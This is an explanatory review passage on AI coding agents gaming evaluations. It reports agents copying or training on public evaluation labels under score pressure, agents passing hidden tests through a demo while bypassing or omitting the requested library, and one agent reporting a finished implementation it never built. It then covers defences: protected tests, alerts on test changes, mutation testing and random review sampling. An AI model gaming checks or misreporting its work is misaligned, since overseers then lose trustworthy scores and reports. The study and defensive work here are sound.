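Many users supervise an agent mainly by watching a score and asking for a better one. Chen, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *Chasing the Public Score*, tested the effect of this on 34 machine-learning tasks from Kaggle, a data-science competition website. The agent's workspace held training data and a public evaluation set with its correct answers (labels), but the agent could not see a second, private evaluation set. In each round the agent edited its program, the harness trained and scored it, and the user's next message reported the public score and asked for an improvement. A run could last up to 30 rounds. Thirteen agents attempted each task three times, for 1,326 runs in total.

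Chen and colleagues counted a run as exploitative if the agent ever used the public labels as a shortcut to a higher score. They found 403 such runs, or 30% (the paper's conclusion gives 462, but its abstract and results give 403). Every task had at least one exploitative run, and Llama 3.3 70B was the only agent with none. The rate was 97.1% for GPT-5.4 and 64.7% for Claude Opus 4.6.

GPT models mostly copied the labels into their predictions, which produces a program that is useless on new data. Claude Opus 4.6 did the same on a task to locate Japanese characters in images, scoring 1.00 on the public set and 0.00 on the private one. Claude models more often trained on the labels. This practice is less clear-cut because extra data can improve a model, but the public score then no longer measures performance on unseen cases.

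Chen and colleagues ranked the agents by their private scores and found that stronger agents exploited more often, with a rank correlation of 0.77 after five rounds and 0.72 after 30. But the 13 agents come from only four model families, and the Llama models and DeepSeek R1 rarely exploited the labels, so the correlation could partly reflect how each developer trains its models. The user in this setup also keeps demanding more even when the agent has reached the limit of what it can do, which leaves an honest agent no good way to finish.

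In a smaller trial with 12 runs per setting, the tone of the user's requests affected how often agents exploited the labels by the fifth round. They did so in 3 runs when the user was polite, 9 when the user demanded "a clear score jump next round!!!", and 5 when the user was insulting. The difference between 9 and 5 could easily be due to chance.

A specific prohibition worked much better than a hint. All 12 runs were exploitative under the default prompt, compared with 9 when the prompt described the labels as part of a held-out test and 1 when it forbade using them for training, tuning, calibration or prediction. Prasad and colleagues' warning in BAITBENCH had little effect. Chen and colleagues' rule probably worked better because it only requires an agent to leave certain labels alone, whereas an agent in BAITBENCH has to recognise which patterns in its ordinary data are shortcuts. Removing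 the labels from the workspace would be safer than either warning.

### A passing demo without a working library

Even accurate tests that an agent cannot read can lead it to depart from the request. In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) asked agents to rebuild an interactive data table, written in the web framework React, as a reusable library for Angular, another web framework. The 222 hidden tests operated the table in a browser through a demo application that was supposed to use the library.

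The researchers ran GitHub's Copilot CLI with two models under three conditions, three times each. In the first condition, the agent had no access to the tests. In the other two, it could run them at any time but saw only their names and results. In one of these two, the prompt also warned that the tests were an aid and not the goal. The researchers then checked whether the demo used the library for selection, sorting, column resizing and keyboard navigation.

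| Condition | Model | Tests passed, of 222 | Runs with a bypassed or missing library function |
|---|---|---|---|
| No access to tests | Claude Opus 4.7 | 165–189 | 0 of 3 |
| No access to tests | GPT-5.5 | 148–173 | 0 of 3 |
| Access, with warning | Claude Opus 4.7 | 222 | 0 of 3 |
| Access, with warning | GPT-5.5 | 161–222 | 2 of 3 |
| Access, no warning | Claude Opus 4.7 | 222 | 2 of 3 |
| Access, no warning | GPT-5.5 | 221–222 | 3 of 3 |

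Agents without access to the tests built real but incomplete libraries. When agents had access, their scores were almost perfect except in one GPT-5.5 run, where the agent never ran the suite. But in 7 of the 12 runs with access, the agent put the working code for at least one function in the demo and either left the library's version unused or never wrote one. In one GPT-5.5 run, the agent reported a finished implementation but delivered a single 1,758-line application file and no library.

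Ma and colleagues confirmed this by replacing library functions with code that does nothing. In one GPT-5.5 run, all 29 resizing tests still passed. In a Claude run whose demo did use the library, 12 of the 29 failed.

The study does not call this reward hacking, because the tests are accurate and a correct library passes all of them. It is still close to gaming, because the task required a reusable library and a new test that used the library in a second application would fail. A team would care more about the missing library than about the label. The study covers one task and 18 runs, so it cannot show how common the behaviour is, but it suggests that acceptance tests should use the product as its users will.

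### Whether maintainers would merge passing patches

Even a patch that does what the tests check may not be good enough to use. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers, the developers who decide what goes into a project, reviewed 296 AI-written patches from three SWE-bench projects and 47 human fixes that the projects had merged, without being told which were AI-written. They accepted only 68% of the human fixes, so METR divided each model's merge rate by 68%.

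On this adjusted scale, the merge rate was about 24 points below the automatic grader's score, and maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the passing patches. Without the adjustment, the difference was 35 points. METR cautions that the agents had one attempt and could not respond to comments, which human developers usually can. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so current agents may do better.

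The maintainers could reject a patch for failing to fix the issue, breaking other code or being poorly written, and they had no category for gaming. They might have rejected a hard-coded answer as a failure to fix the issue, but they would probably have accepted a good fix copied from the project's history. The difference therefore measures how much passing tests overstates readiness to merge, and is not a rate of gaming.

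### Protected tests and alerts

A team can start its own audit with acceptance tests that the agent cannot read or edit. Someone other than the agent should write them from the original request, and a separate system should run them on a fresh build, as in a hardened benchmark. Ma and colleagues' results are a good reason to hold back some of these tests until the agent marks the work as finished.

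Alerts on changed tests need to be selective. Milanese and colleagues compared 18,375 merged pull requests written with agents and 95,759 without detectable agent involvement, all from 391 Java repositories. About 60% of each group changed test code, so an alert on every test change would flag most pull requests.

Among pull requests of similar size in the same repositories, those involving an agent had about 1.5 times the odds of adding tests as those without one. Their odds of modifying existing tests were about a quarter to a third lower, and their odds of deleting tests were also lower. Agents therefore do not seem to delete tests unusually often, but these figures do not measure whether their edits weakened the tests they changed.

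A more useful alert would flag deleted or skipped tests, changed expected values, regenerated snapshots and new test configuration, so that a person can check whether the request called for them. Without an alert, these changes may get little attention. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) reports that in projects that merge some work without review, 69% of agents' test changes went in unreviewed, compared with 25% of their bug fixes.

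### Planting faults to test the tests

If an agent wrote the tests, the team also needs to know whether they would catch a fault. Mutation testing measures this by planting small faults, called mutants, in a working program. As *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (2026) defines it, a test kills a mutant if it passes on the original program and fails on the altered one. Then

mutation score = mutants killed / mutants planted.

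Suppose a shop gives a discount on orders of $100 or more, and a mutant changes the rule to orders over $100. Tests with orders of $50 and $200 run every line of the code and pass on both versions. Only a test with an order of exactly $100 kills the mutant. Line coverage would not reveal this weakness because it records only which lines the tests run.

In *TestSuiteBench* (2026), agents wrote test suites from detailed specifications, and Sol's suites killed only 25.5% of the mutants. One mutant misbehaved only when given two input files, and Sol's tests always supplied one. When the researchers replaced the specifications with the developers' own, briefer documentation, the score fell to 4.0%. This is worrying because real projects often have only brief documentation.

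*Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests* (2026) reports more favourable results, with average scores of 75% for Claude, 65% for Cursor, 55% for Codex and 57% for human-written tests. The two studies planted different faults in different programs, so their scores are not comparable. A team would have to measure the tests in its own projects.

Mutation testing finds weak tests by making small changes to code and checking whether the tests fail, but it can miss gamed code. A lookup table of expected outputs would score well, because changing an entry makes the matching test fail. Mutation testing also misses absent features, because there is no code to change. It would have exposed the bypassed libraries in Ma and colleagues' study, because the tests kept passing whatever happened to the library's code. A perfect score is not always possible, because some changes do not affect what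 the program does.

### How many changes to review

Random human review can find problems that no alert anticipates, and it puts a limit on how common gaming could be. If a share p of accepted changes is gamed, the chance that a random sample of n contains none is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives an upper bound with 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.

If reviewers find no gaming in 300 changes, the upper bound on the share of gamed changes is about 1%, assuming they miss nothing. If they catch only a fraction s of gamed changes, the bound is 1/s times as high.

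| Changes reviewed, no gaming found | Reviewers catch all | Reviewers catch 70% | Reviewers catch 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | 8.3% | 11.6% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.2% | 5.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.4% | 2.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.4% | 0.6% |

A bound of 1% still allows up to 100 gamed changes in 10,000. If the reviewers find one gamed change among the 300, the bound rises to about 1.6%. The bound is also looser for any subgroup. If only 30 of the 300 changes touched the test configuration, and the reviewers found no gaming in them, gaming could still affect up to 9.5% of such changes.

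The sample has to be random, because a team that reviews only suspicious changes learns little about the rest. The results apply only to the agent, model version and instructions that produced the changes. A team can estimate how much gaming its reviewers miss by mixing in changes it has deliberately gamed. A language-model judge can read every change, but it misses some gaming too, so the random sample should include changes that the judge has cleared.

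### Faults that appear later

Some faults appear only after a team has merged a change. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues followed 4,505 merged agent pull requests for 30 days and found that 4.5% needed a later fix. Agents' changes had 1.62 times the odds of needing a fix compared with human changes from the same repositories and period (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39). Half of the fixes made within 30 days came in the first week. The agents' work dates from December 2024 to July 2025, so the rates may not apply to newer models.

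For 22.9% of the agents' changes, a later bug fix touched at least one of the same files, but people and a language-model judge confirmed that it repaired the original change in only about a fifth of those cases. An automatic count based on shared files would therefore exaggerate how often the agents' changes needed fixing by about five times. The agent that made the original change also wrote 69.6% of the confirmed fixes, so the fixes need the same checks as the first version.

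A later fix is evidence of a fault, but the fault may have nothing to do with gaming. A low rate of fixes is only weak evidence that an agent is not gaming the tests, because weakened tests make faults harder to notice.

### What an accepted change costs

The agent's bill is only part of the cost of an accepted change. Cost per success should also include the time people spend on review, rework and later repairs.

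The most direct measurement of rework is small and old. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the maintainers' tests on 38% of a set of real issues. METR reviewed 15 of its pull requests by hand, judged none ready to merge, and estimated that a person would need an average of 42 minutes to make each one ready.

Suppose an agent writes 100 changes at $5 each. A developer paid $100 an hour spends 15 minutes reviewing each change, then 42 minutes on each of the 50 that need repair. The agent costs $500, the review $2,500 and the rework $3,500, or $65 per change in total. If five of the changes later prove defective and cost $400 each to trace and repair, the total rises to $8,500. The other 95 changes really do the task, so each success costs about $89, of which about $5 is the agent's bill. A gamed change that gets through review can look cheapest, because nobody spends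 time on rework until the fault appears.

Other studies measure review effort but don't price it. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds for AI-written code than for human-written code. Tests often need further work too. *Do Autonomous Agents Contribute Test Code?* (2026) examined agents' pull requests that touched tests only in the first version, and found later changes to those test files in 4% of Codex's pull requests and 59% of Devin's.

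*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company that aimed to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer. The company nearly reached its goal after ten months, but the number of pull requests per reviewer doubled. Automated review came to cover more changes than human review, and people increasingly approved changes without comment. The rates of reverts and later fixes stayed flat, which is reassuring, although reviewers who look less closely may notice fewer faults.

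Some agent pull requests take much less review effort than others, so teams can save some of their reviewers' time. *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) examined 33,707 agent pull requests and found that 28.3% merged instantly, while a minority took a lot of effort to review. A model that used simple features such as file types and patch size could find 69% of the high-effort pull requests by selecting 20% of the total. Such a model can help a team schedule its reviewers, but because it predicts effort rather than gaming, it may miss a gamed change that is short and looks routine.
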